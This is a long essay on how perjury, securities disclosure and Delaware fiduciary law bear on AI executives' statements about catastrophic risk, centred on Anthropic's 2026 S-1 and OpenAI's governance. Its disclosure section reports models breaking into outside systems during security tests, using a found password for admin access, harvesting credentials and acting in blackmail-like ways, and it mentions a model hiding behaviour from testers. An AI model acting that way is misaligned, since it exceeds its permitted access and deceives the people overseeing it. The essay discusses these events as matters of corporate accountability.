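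Nothing in that exchange looks like perjury. Altman answered the question as Blumenthal had put it. His second answer was true but vague, and no senator asked him for a probability. Without Marcus, though, the senators might have moved on believing that unemployment worried Altman most.

Prosecutions for lying to Congress are rare, and the successful ones tend to involve facts that somebody can look up. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to telling two committees that talks about building a tower in Moscow had ended in January 2016, although they had continued until about June.

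### Whether a probability can be a false answer

Suppose a chief executive tells his board that he puts the chance of AI killing a million people by 2035 at 20%. A week later, he tells a senator under oath that he puts it at 1%. Fraud law treats a person's belief as a fact, and by the same reasoning he has misreported a fact to the senator.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in hospice care. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays for hospice care if a doctor certifies that the patient probably has six months or less to live. In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), the government argued that a hospice company had billed for patients who weren't terminally ill, relying mainly on a doctor who disagreed with the prognoses. A federal appeals court held that reasonable disagreement between doctors doesn't make a certification false. But it would be false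 if the certifying doctor didn't believe it, had never looked at the patient's records, or had reached a conclusion that no reasonable doctor could reach.

AseraCare was a civil case, and another appeals court has since rejected part of its reasoning, but the first of those grounds fits an AI executive well. Under it, he may tell Congress that the risk is 1% when most experts think it is 10%, provided he believes it. The third ground fits him badly, because almost any estimate of the risk could pass as reasonable. Doctors have watched thousands of people die of the same diseases, which limits what a reasonable doctor can predict, but nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

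The remaining issue is whether the executive was sincere. He could say that he changed his mind over the weekend, or that 20% was a figure of speech, but these explanations would be harder to defend if the board had used his number to set a budget.

A careful questioner would therefore ask about records as well as beliefs. Two such questions are "Has anyone at your company put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% in writing, and did you read it?" and "Which tests did your safety staff say they no longer trusted?" The answers to both can be checked against emails. Boeing and Volkswagen had to answer similar questions, and the public would still learn a good deal from the answers about what the company's leaders have reason to fear.

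An executive can avoid all of this by sending a policy director who doesn't know the answers. Boeing's 2025 agreement includes a useful safeguard: when its term ends, the chief executive must personally certify that the company has reported any evidence of fraud against regulators or airlines. The certificate counts as a statement to the government under section 1001. Chief executives of AI companies could sign a similar certificate stating whether their companies had given federal testers every internal assessment of catastrophic risk that the chief executive had seen, so prosecutors would know who had signed a false one.

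## What securities law requires companies to tell investors

Before an American company first sells shares to the public, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires it to file a registration statement, usually an S-1, that describes what could go wrong at the company. The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors must sign it, and buyers can sue all of them if it is misleading.

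In September 2026, while lawyers were preparing Anthropic's S-1, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* described "we might cause the end of civilization" as "a doozy of a risk factor". The State of AI argued that existential risk had until then been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". A misleading sentence about it in an S-1 could cost billions of dollars.

### Three rules

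Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what filings must contain, requires a section called "Risk Factors". The section must describe the material factors that make the company's shares "speculative or risky" and explain concisely how each one affects the company or the shares, but Item 105 does not mention probabilities. The SEC discourages warnings that could apply to any business. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must also provide a summary of no more than two pages.

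Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that a rule required or that readers needed to understand the rest. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and they usually don't need to have read the document. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and officers can avoid liability if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what they signed.

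Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, forbids lies and half-truths in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. It applies to interviews and press releases as well as filings, so a listed company's chief executive can violate it with a statement on a podcast. Investors who sue must prove that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, and that they lost money because of it. The SEC doesn't have to prove a loss, and it can use other provisions to punish carelessness, as it did when it fined Boeing's chief executive.

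| | Item 105 | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it apply? | Registration statements and regular reports | Registration statements | Any statement connected with trading in a security |
| Must the speaker be at fault? | No | Not the company; officers and directors can plead reasonable care | Yes, through intent or recklessness |
| Does it cover a pure omission? | Yes, if the risk is material | Yes, if a rule required the fact | No |
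| Who can enforce it? | The SEC | People who bought the shares | Buyers, sellers, the SEC and prosecutors |

### Probability times magnitude

All three rules depend on whether a fact is material. The leading case concerns Basic, a company that discussed a merger with Combustion Engineering in 1977 and 1978 and publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. Its board then endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had already sold for less sued the company. Basic argued that the talks weren't material until the two sides agreed on a price and structure.

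The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. For an event that may never happen, materiality depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A merger is so important to a small company that even early talks can be material.

Suppose investors value an AI company at $1 trillion on the assumption that no catastrophe will ruin it. Its chief executive believes there is a 10% chance that one will make the shares worthless. If he is right, the expected loss is

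$$0.10 \times \$1 \text{ trillion} = \$100 \text{ billion},$$

so a share that costs $100 is worth $90. Hardly any investor would shrug at that. The SEC's accounting staff accept 5% as a rough first threshold for errors in a company's accounts, below which an error probably doesn't matter unless something else about it does. By that yardstick, even a 5% chance of total loss would be material.

The calculation treats the executive's belief as the true probability, though, and investors may not. Suppose they have been assuming a 2% chance, and after hearing his 10% they settle on 5%. Learning his belief then changes the company's value by

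$$(0.05 - 0.02) \times \$1 \text{ trillion} = \$30 \text{ billion}.$$

That is still a lot of money. But if he has been saying 10% on podcasts for years, investors have presumably already accounted for it, and repeating the figure in a filing would change nothing.

A risk of human extinction is harder to call material to investors than a risk of a disaster that bankrupts one AI company. An investor who fears that AI will kill everyone can't protect herself by buying government bonds instead, because she would die too. The news might persuade her to save less and spend more now, but it gives her little reason to prefer one investment to another. Suppose that four of the executive's ten percentage points are for extinction, and the other six are for disasters that humanity survives but the company doesn't. The expected loss that the investor could avoid by putting her money elsewhere is then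 $60 billion.

The court also wrote in a footnote to *Basic* that silence isn't misleading unless there is a duty to speak, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. An executive who refuses to answer any questions about his estimate is therefore fairly safe under Rule 10b-5, unless the estimate contradicts something he has already said.

### Opinions

Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The federal government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained when an opinion like this can violate Section 11.

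A sincere opinion isn't untrue just because it turns out to be wrong, but an opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold it. Even a sincere opinion can mislead because of what the speaker leaves out. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume somebody checked. If the company never asked a lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, the statement is misleading.

Justice Elena Kagan added that a company needn't report every internal doubt. If six senior lawyers approve a contract and one junior lawyer objects, the company can leave out the objection, because investors know that big decisions rarely have unanimous support.

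An AI company that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" would risk the same kinds of liability. If the chief executive privately thought the safeguards were hopeless, the statement would be false. If he sincerely believed it but had never asked his safety team, or had asked and heard that nobody trusted the tests, it would probably be misleading. One engineer's worries in a team of hundreds wouldn't make it misleading, but Anthropic could not dismiss Evan Hubinger's doubts on that basis, since he leads its alignment research.

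*Omnicare* makes insincerity and ignorance risky. It doesn't oblige a company to have an opinion about catastrophe, or to print one it has.

### Pure omissions

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel, including large amounts of a heavy, high-sulphur oil that ships burned. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule that would sharply limit sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule with investors. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by about 41%.

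Moab Partners, an investment firm, argued that an SEC rule on known trends required Macquarie to disclose the danger, and that its silence was therefore fraud under Rule 10b-5. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions, even when another rule required the company to speak. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

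The court noted that Section 11 covers pure omissions, so a company's duty to investors is strongest when it sells shares through a registration statement. If it later drops a serious risk from its annual report without saying anything misleading, the SEC can still act, but shareholders generally can't sue over the omission.

### Warning of something that has already happened

In March 2018, Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention, and the company did not disclose the bug. Google's parent, Alphabet, had described privacy failures in its risk factors as something that could happen, and in April and July it told investors that those risk factors hadn't materially changed.

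In 2021, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states ruled that investors could sue Alphabet, because a warning that treats a danger as purely hypothetical can mislead if it has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same court went further in a 2023 case against Facebook, now Meta. Facebook had warned in its 2016 annual report that outsiders might misuse people's data, though it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet harmed its business, so the risk it had described was still only a risk. The appeals court disagreed and let the claim proceed. The Supreme Court heard arguments in Facebook's appeal in November 2024, then dismissed the case without deciding it, which left the ruling in place.

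The rule against describing past events as mere possibilities may be the most useful of these rules for AI companies, because incidents leave records, whereas nobody can check whether an executive truly fears a rogue AI. For example, a company describes a past event as a possibility if it warns that its models "could" escape a test environment after one already has.

### What Anthropic told investors

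Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section is 69,800 words long, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

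The most quoted warning in Anthropic's SEC filing is that, without appropriate safeguards, sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a lot of autonomy (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic attributes this concern indirectly, to unnamed people "within our organization" and to outsiders, including officials and others in the industry.

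Anthropic amended the S-1 a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment included new language about the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic now expected that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

| Subject | What Anthropic disclosed | Had it happened already? | Reported by |
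|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | Four models got into real outside systems during security tests | Yes | Mills |
| Blackmail | AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail | Yes | Mills |
| Safeguards | They are incomplete, and people have got around them | Yes | ABC News |
| Weapons | Its best models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons | The abilities, yes | ABC News |
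| Oversight | Agents may work faster than human reviewers can follow | No | Mills |
| Rogue systems | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | No | Ortutay |
| Insurance | The whole industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe | No | Nolan |
| Its own candour | Its statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation" | No | Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* |

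Anthropic's lawyers appear to have taken the Alphabet ruling into account. The company disclosed past failures as well as future risk, writing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It also described an intrusion in which a model found a password and used it to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information.

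Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Under *Omnicare*, an investor can assume that the company investigated properly before saying so. If staff had hardly examined the logs, or had found something that suggested otherwise, the statement could be misleading despite its careful wording.

The new language about acceleration carries a similar risk. If Anthropic had already met its own definition of significant acceleration when the registration statement took effect, "may imminently" would have described something that had already happened as a future possibility. But it would be hard to prove that Anthropic had met the definition by then, because the company told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, as quoted in Carpenter (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO statement*.

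### The missing probability

Press accounts of the S-1 quote no management estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Nolan reports Dario Amodei's personal estimate of 10–25%, but says he gave it outside the filing. Investors can't learn from the sentence about concerns "within our organization" how many people are concerned, how senior they are or how likely they think catastrophe is.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. He also notes that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. An investor who read only the S-1 could easily miss that Hubinger, whose job is to make such systems safe, fears them.

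The law almost certainly didn't require Anthropic to state a probability. Item 105 requires a description of the risk, and no SEC rule requires companies to estimate how likely it is. Anthropic's lawyers also had a good reason to leave a probability out. In 1995 Congress protected companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that come with adequate warnings, but it excluded forecasts in initial public offerings, so a percentage in an S-1 would have less legal protection than one in a later annual report.

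A shareholder could still argue that the sentence is a half-truth. "Concerns have been raised within our organization" could describe a few nervous researchers, and it omits that the chief executive who signed the document has put the chance of disaster as high as one in four. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the legal claim would probably fail because Amodei's estimate is easy to find, and repeating it would hardly have changed the total mix of information.

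That defence depends entirely on his having spoken in public. An executive who had told only his board that he put the risk at 20% would face a serious chance of liability if he signed the same sentence. Investors would have no other way to learn that a top executive shared the concern, and Section 11 doesn't require proof that he meant to hide it.

Length can also be a problem, because courts sometimes treat a fact as undisclosed if a company has buried it among trivia. In 93 pages, a less dramatic risk, such as the chance that human reviewers won't keep up with AI agents, could more easily get lost than the risk of extinction, which made headlines within hours.

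SEC staff can press a company for clearer language before its registration takes effect. Their letters normally become public at least 20 business days after the review ends, which in Anthropic's case means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The staff don't vouch for what the company files, and a notice on the cover of Anthropic's S-1 states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

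### SpaceX, and what investors did

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Ortutay counted 38 pages of risk factors in its filing of more than 250 pages, though these also had to cover rockets and satellites. On AI, the company warned that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot Grok carried heightened risks, such as explicit images of people who hadn't agreed to them. Mills wrote that Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes, which suggests that SpaceX's warnings did not go that far.

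Elon Musk's estimate of 10–20% overlaps with Amodei's range, yet their companies gave investors very different accounts of the danger. The rules can allow this because both estimates were public and a company has wide discretion over how much to say about a risk, so long as what it says isn't misleading.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite its warnings. The company first proposed $70 to $78 a share, according to ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026), and then sold at $83. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the IPO raised a record $81.3 billion and that trading opened at $111.50 on November 19. The shares closed that day at $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026).

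Investors may have disbelieved the warnings, known about them for years, or reasoned that extinction would ruin every other investment too. The price alone doesn't show which explanation is right. But it does suggest that an AI company can tell investors about a possible catastrophe and still sell its shares, which weakens the case for keeping quiet to protect the business.

If the S-1 turns out to be misleading, Section 11 limits what buyers can recover. Damages start from the price they paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. Somebody who bought at $111.50 on the first morning and later sold at $90 would get nothing under Section 11, because $90 is above the $83 offering price. All the buyers together could recover no more than the offering raised. The catastrophe in the earlier tort example killed a million people and did $10 trillion of damage, more than a hundred times what the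 offering raised.

### People who own no shares

Securities law protects investors against financial loss. A nurse in Manila who owns no Anthropic shares can't sue under any of these rules, even if the company misleads her about the chance that its technology will kill her. She can read the S-1 free online, but she benefits only because the company had to inform investors.

The focus on investors also means that a company has to disclose a harm only if it could eventually reduce the value of the shares. Anthropic accordingly warned that a failure to keep its safety measures up to date with its models "could adversely affect our business", according to Ortutay. This is a bizarre way to describe a possible catastrophe, but Item 105 calls for it. If a model would do terrible damage that nobody could trace back to its developer, the developer might have little to disclose.

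OpenAI has to tell its investors much less because it is still private. Section 11 doesn't apply to private share sales, and a company that raises money only from wealthy or professional investors doesn't have to give them an Item 105 list of risks. OpenAI filed a confidential draft registration statement with the SEC in June 2026 but paused its plans to list in September. SEC staff may have read the company's account of its catastrophic risks, but the public can't until it revives the offering and files publicly.

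Rule 10b-5 applies to private sales. If Sam Altman told a fund that he saw no serious chance of catastrophe while believing there was one, and the fund bought shares and lost money as a result, it could sue him for fraud. Private companies that sell their staff more than $10 million of shares in a year must also tell them about the risks of the investment. An OpenAI engineer may therefore have a stronger legal claim to a written warning than a ChatGPT user does, but only to a warning about the risks to her shares.

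Now that Anthropic is public, it must update its risk factors in annual reports and note material changes each quarter. But Section 11 doesn't normally cover those reports, and after *Macquarie* shareholders can't sue over a pure omission from them. If Amodei's private estimate rose to 50% next year, he would have no general duty to announce it. He would have to be careful about reassuring anyone, though, because what he says in interviews could mislead people who trade the shares.

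### A statement for everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, has proposed that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to other people. It would draw on a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam from court cases, investigations and news reports. His examples include a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material and people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. He notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants the company to explain who checks its AI and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

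This proposal addresses the nurse's problem because it would count harms whether or not shareholders ever paid for them. It also fits Anthropic's legal form, since a public benefit corporation must consider the people its conduct affects. It would have some force even without a new statute, because investors would read the statement and a lie in it could violate Rule 10b-5.

The statement is less well suited to catastrophic risk, because a register of harms that people have already suffered can't include one that nobody has suffered yet. A company could fill hundreds of pages from the register without revealing what its leaders expect. The statement would need a separate section in which the chief executive gave his own view of the worst outcomes, with reasons. Chakravorti also suggests only that Anthropic publish the statement voluntarily. The company most willing to do so would be the one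 that has already said the most, and Anthropic already lists its public statements about AI risks as a possible liability in court.

The economist Ilan Strauss and co-authors have proposed using the SEC to require disclosure about AI. Unlike a system of voluntary statements, the SEC has standard forms, staff who challenge vague answers, a public archive where anyone can compare wording from year to year, and officers' signatures that courts take seriously. A rule that applied to every listed developer would also remove the disadvantage of being franker than one's rivals. If SpaceX and Anthropic had to answer the same questions about incidents, test failures and the views of their safety staff, investors could see whether the gap between 38 pages and 93 reflected a difference in the dangers or in how the companies' lawyers write.

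However, SEC staff are better at reading balance sheets than safety evaluations, and the agency's authority rests mainly on protecting investors. The SEC tried something similar for climate change in March 2024, when it adopted a rule that would have made listed companies disclose climate risks and, in some cases, their emissions. Opponents sued, arguing that the SEC was using investors as an excuse to inform everybody else. The SEC suspended the rule within weeks and stopped defending it in court a year later. Companies and states would probably raise the same objection to an AI rule.

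Unless Congress extended it, even a rule that survived would apply only to companies subject to the SEC's reporting requirements, so OpenAI could avoid it by staying private.

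## What directors and officers must know and report inside the company

A private company can avoid most of the SEC's disclosure rules, but it still has a board of directors, which can't control a danger it doesn't know about. Corporate law requires directors to try to find out about serious problems, and it requires officers, the executives who run the company day to day, to report them. Directors and officers owe these duties to the company and its stockholders, not to the people its products might kill.

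The details of these duties depend on where a company is incorporated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet chose Delaware, whose courts have written most of the law on the subject. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. On *Check Engine Light*, a 2026 podcast from the law firm Freshfields, the defence lawyer Doru Gavril said that Texas and Nevada might be a little more permissive.

### Two ways to fail

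The duty of oversight comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company whose employees had paid doctors for referring patients. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles company disputes, said directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about such problems reaches them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's supreme court adopted this rule and described two ways to break it:

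1. The directors never tried to set up any system for reporting problems to the board.
2. They had a system but deliberately failed to monitor it or ignored its warnings.

Either way, the plaintiff must prove bad faith, which means the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough. The bank in *Stone* had paid $50 million because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions as the law required. Its directors still won, because they had set up a compliance programme and received regular reports on it.

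Directors almost always won these cases until Chief Justice Leo Strine's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a Texas company that makes almost nothing but ice cream, had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. According to the stockholder who sued, nobody told the board about the tests. The minutes for 2014 mention sanitation only once, when a manager reported that an outside audit "went well". The listeria spread to the company's products and killed three people.

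Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had safety manuals and that regulators inspected its factories. Strine replied that this showed, at best, that managers were following routine rules. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no requirement that managers report on it. For the same reason, the directors of a frontier developer couldn't rely on the staff's safety tests unless somebody regularly brought them the results.

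Boeing's board did little better over the 737 MAX. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn described what stockholders had found in the company's records. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. Muilenburg, the chief executive, wrote to the directors about a week after the first crash and assured them the plane was safe. The board's first call about the crash was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay their own investigation, and a second 737 MAX crashed the following month.

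Zurn called management's reports to the board "one-sided at best and false at worst", but she didn't excuse the directors, who had never demanded better ones. She let the claims against them proceed on both grounds. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The passengers' families got none of it, because the injured party in this kind of case is the company.

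### What officers owe the board

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster's ruling in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) made the duty to report upwards much clearer. Stockholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and committing some himself. Laster held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. They must deal with warning signs in their own area or report them upwards, including information that "a senior officer or the board would wish to have".

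An executive's belief could well fit that description, since any sensible board would want to know that its chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. But Laster also wrote that officers must pass on "facts" that could affect the board's decisions, and a defence lawyer would say that a hunch about the future isn't a fact. The reasons for the hunch often are facts, though. If the chief executive is worried because a model hid its behaviour from testers, he has to tell the directors that it did so.

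Junior officers have less to report than a chief executive, who is responsible for the whole company and so can't say that safety is outside his area. A sales director who privately fears that AI will cause human extinction can give that reason for not reporting her fear, unless she has credible evidence that the company is breaking the law.

Officers, like directors, are liable only for bad faith. A chief executive who has discussed his estimate of catastrophic risk on podcasts can reasonably assume that his directors have heard it. He would be much more likely to be liable if he had kept it from them because he expected them to delay a launch if they knew.

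Even then, stockholders might not be able to sue him. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Stockholders can take over only if they show that at least half the directors couldn't decide impartially. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the stockholders hadn't shown this. The McDonald's case ended the same way five weeks after Laster's ruling, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). Blue Bell was an exception. One of its directors had started as an assistant to the chief executive's father and risen to finance chief, and the family had led a campaign to name a college building after the director. Strine doubted that he could fairly decide whether to sue them.

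So an officer who keeps the board in the dark is more likely to lose his job than a lawsuit.

### Safety failure or business risk

The biggest obstacle to using these rules for catastrophic risk is *In re Citigroup* (2009). Citigroup lost billions of dollars when the American housing market collapsed, and stockholders said its directors had ignored public warnings. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim. The bank had procedures for monitoring risk, and the court said that directors aren't personally liable for a "failure to predict the future and to properly evaluate business risk". Companies exist to take business risks, and judges can't easily tell whether a loss came from a bad decision or bad luck.

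Gavril's test for board oversight is whether a product can injure or kill people or cause very large economic losses. If it can, directors need to have controls, test them, and act on what they learn. He thinks directors lose oversight cases much more easily than they did ten years ago. Catastrophic AI risk plainly meets his test, but he was giving boards prudent advice, and courts have so far required less of directors than prudent lawyers recommend.

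Statutes on frontier AI make oversight claims easier. California, for example, now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Directors who knowingly let their company ignore that law couldn't defend this as a business decision, because Delaware doesn't allow directors to break the law for profit.

| What the board hears | How a Delaware court would probably treat it |
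|---|---|
| The company has stopped following its published safety framework | Legal compliance, if a statute requires the company to follow it |
| Its agents have escaped from a test environment and attacked another company | A known safety failure that the directors must not ignore |
| The safety staff no longer trust the tests for the current model | Probably a warning sign, especially if a statute requires those tests |
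| The chief executive sees a 20% chance of catastrophe from systems nobody has built | Closer to business risk |

Courts would probably treat human extinction like a bad bet on mortgages, absurd as that may seem. A judge who can't say whether Citigroup should have foreseen a fall in house prices is very unlikely to say whether 20% is the right estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. The directors would only have to show that they had listened, asked questions and made a decision.

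If the chief executive tells his board about the 20% risk and it votes to keep building, he has done his duty to report. A court would be reluctant to overrule the vote, even if the decision was terrible.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and the main business of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose.

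Under the same statute, this balancing requirement doesn't give directors any duty to the people affected. Directors' balancing decisions also satisfy their duties to stockholders if they are informed, disinterested, and not so bad that nobody "of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A stockholder could argue that accepting a one-in-five chance of catastrophe fails even this test. The directors would reply that the figure is disputed and that stopping would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

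A ruling in July 2026 shows how strong this protection is. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes a dispute at MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that was running short of cash. An independent committee of its board approved a deal that let two lenders raise their holding from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. The court held that the directors didn't have to pursue the highest price for stockholders alone, and dismissed the case because their decision was informed and disinterested. Nobody had accused them of neglecting the public, so the court didn't have to decide what a fair balance would be.

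Directors have a reason to ask awkward questions, because their decisions must be "informed" to be protected. If they approve a dangerous model without asking what the chief executive or the head of safety expects, they will find it harder to claim the protection. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to inform themselves about all three interests and record this in their minutes.

At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must also send its stockholders a statement on how it has served its purpose and the people it affects. The statement has to cover four things:

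- the board's objectives
- the standards it uses to measure progress
- factual information about the results
- an assessment of the company's success

The board chooses the objectives and standards, so it could count safety tests and leave out its leaders' fears. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures under this rule describe "effort rather than results". The company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

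Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over how directors strike the balance. In a listed company, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first-day closing price of $97, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, while 2% of the company was worth $26 billion. Going public therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. Plaintiffs must usually have owned their shares when the directors made the decision, so people who buy shares after a disaster usually can't sue over the decisions that led to it.

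### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders". The company concluded early on that this wasn't enough and set up a trust whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's S-1, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. For most other votes, a special share gives the seven co-founders a combined 50.1% of the voting power.

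If the trustees thought that Dario Amodei was hiding the danger from the board, they could choose directors who would insist on answers. But they can't act on a fear nobody has told them about, and Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it could restructure in October 2025 only if the attorneys general of Delaware and California did not object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new public benefit corporation. The foundation received a stake of about 26%, but a special class of stock would let it control the board even if it sold that stake (Bracy 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

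In return, OpenAI made commitments to both states. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says they ensure "safety will be prioritized". According to Delaware's attorney general, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission, not the stockholders' profits, on questions of safety and security, and the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the corporation's board meetings and see its board papers. On paper, this arrangement is stricter than Anthropic's, which lets directors weigh profit against safety.

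Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, which is an obvious weakness. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, counts 11 foundation directors, of whom only Kolter and Paul Christiano aren't on both boards, so the other nine are responsible for supervising themselves. Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who wasn't on the corporation's board.

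The attorneys general can check on OpenAI from outside. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in November that Delaware's Department of Justice had served the company with an investigative subpoena. An official who thinks OpenAI has broken its commitments can demand emails as well as minutes, without owning any shares.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares these two companies with Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, and concludes that all three put financial interests first in any conflict. This slightly overstates the case, since Anthropic risked billions of dollars of revenue when it refused the Pentagon's terms. But the costs of training AI put all three under heavy pressure, and no trustee or foundation director has yet publicly stopped a launch because of an executive's private fears.

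### Telling the board and telling the public

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Investors pressed for his return and nearly all the staff threatened to quit. Within a week, Altman was reinstated and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

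Altman's firing shows that a board can dismiss a chief executive for a lack of candour without a lawsuit or proof of fraud. It offers little evidence about disclosing catastrophic risk, because a law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI's next board attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. The firm also found that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

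The directors told the public almost nothing about their reasons, which is probably part of why they lost. Their silence was normal, because a board that learns something alarming from an executive usually has to keep it confidential. The duty of oversight does not require the board to warn anyone outside the company. An executive can therefore satisfy Delaware law by telling his directors everything, even if nobody informs the people who bear the risk.

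The law is stricter about what directors say than about what they keep to themselves. In *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), stockholders of Mercury Finance, a lender, accused its directors of overstating profits for years. The company had lost almost all its value, about $2 billion. Delaware's supreme court held that directors who knowingly give stockholders false information about the company breach their duty, even if they aren't asking for a vote. (If they are asking for one, they must disclose everything material.)

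*Malone* covers public statements as well as letters to stockholders. Amodei and Altman are both directors, so either could breach this duty by publicly telling investors that his company's safeguards rule out a catastrophe while believing they do not. Only stockholders could sue. The rule also covers private companies such as OpenAI.

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor quoted by Board Agenda in 2023, thinks company boards can't handle catastrophic AI risk. He argues that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for even a safety-minded board to "pull the plug", so governments have to regulate it. He is surely right that a board is poorly placed to stop an AI that is already out of control, but it may still be the first group to learn of a problem if somebody reports it.

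### Minutes, memos and a diary

Stockholders can find out what a board knew by demanding to see the company's records. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Stockholders in both the Blue Bell and Boeing cases relied on documents they obtained this way. In 2025 Delaware limited most of these inspections to formal records such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. Stockholders could still obtain a memo telling the directors that the chief executive sees a 20% chance of catastrophe, but probably not an email in which the chief executive said so to a friend.

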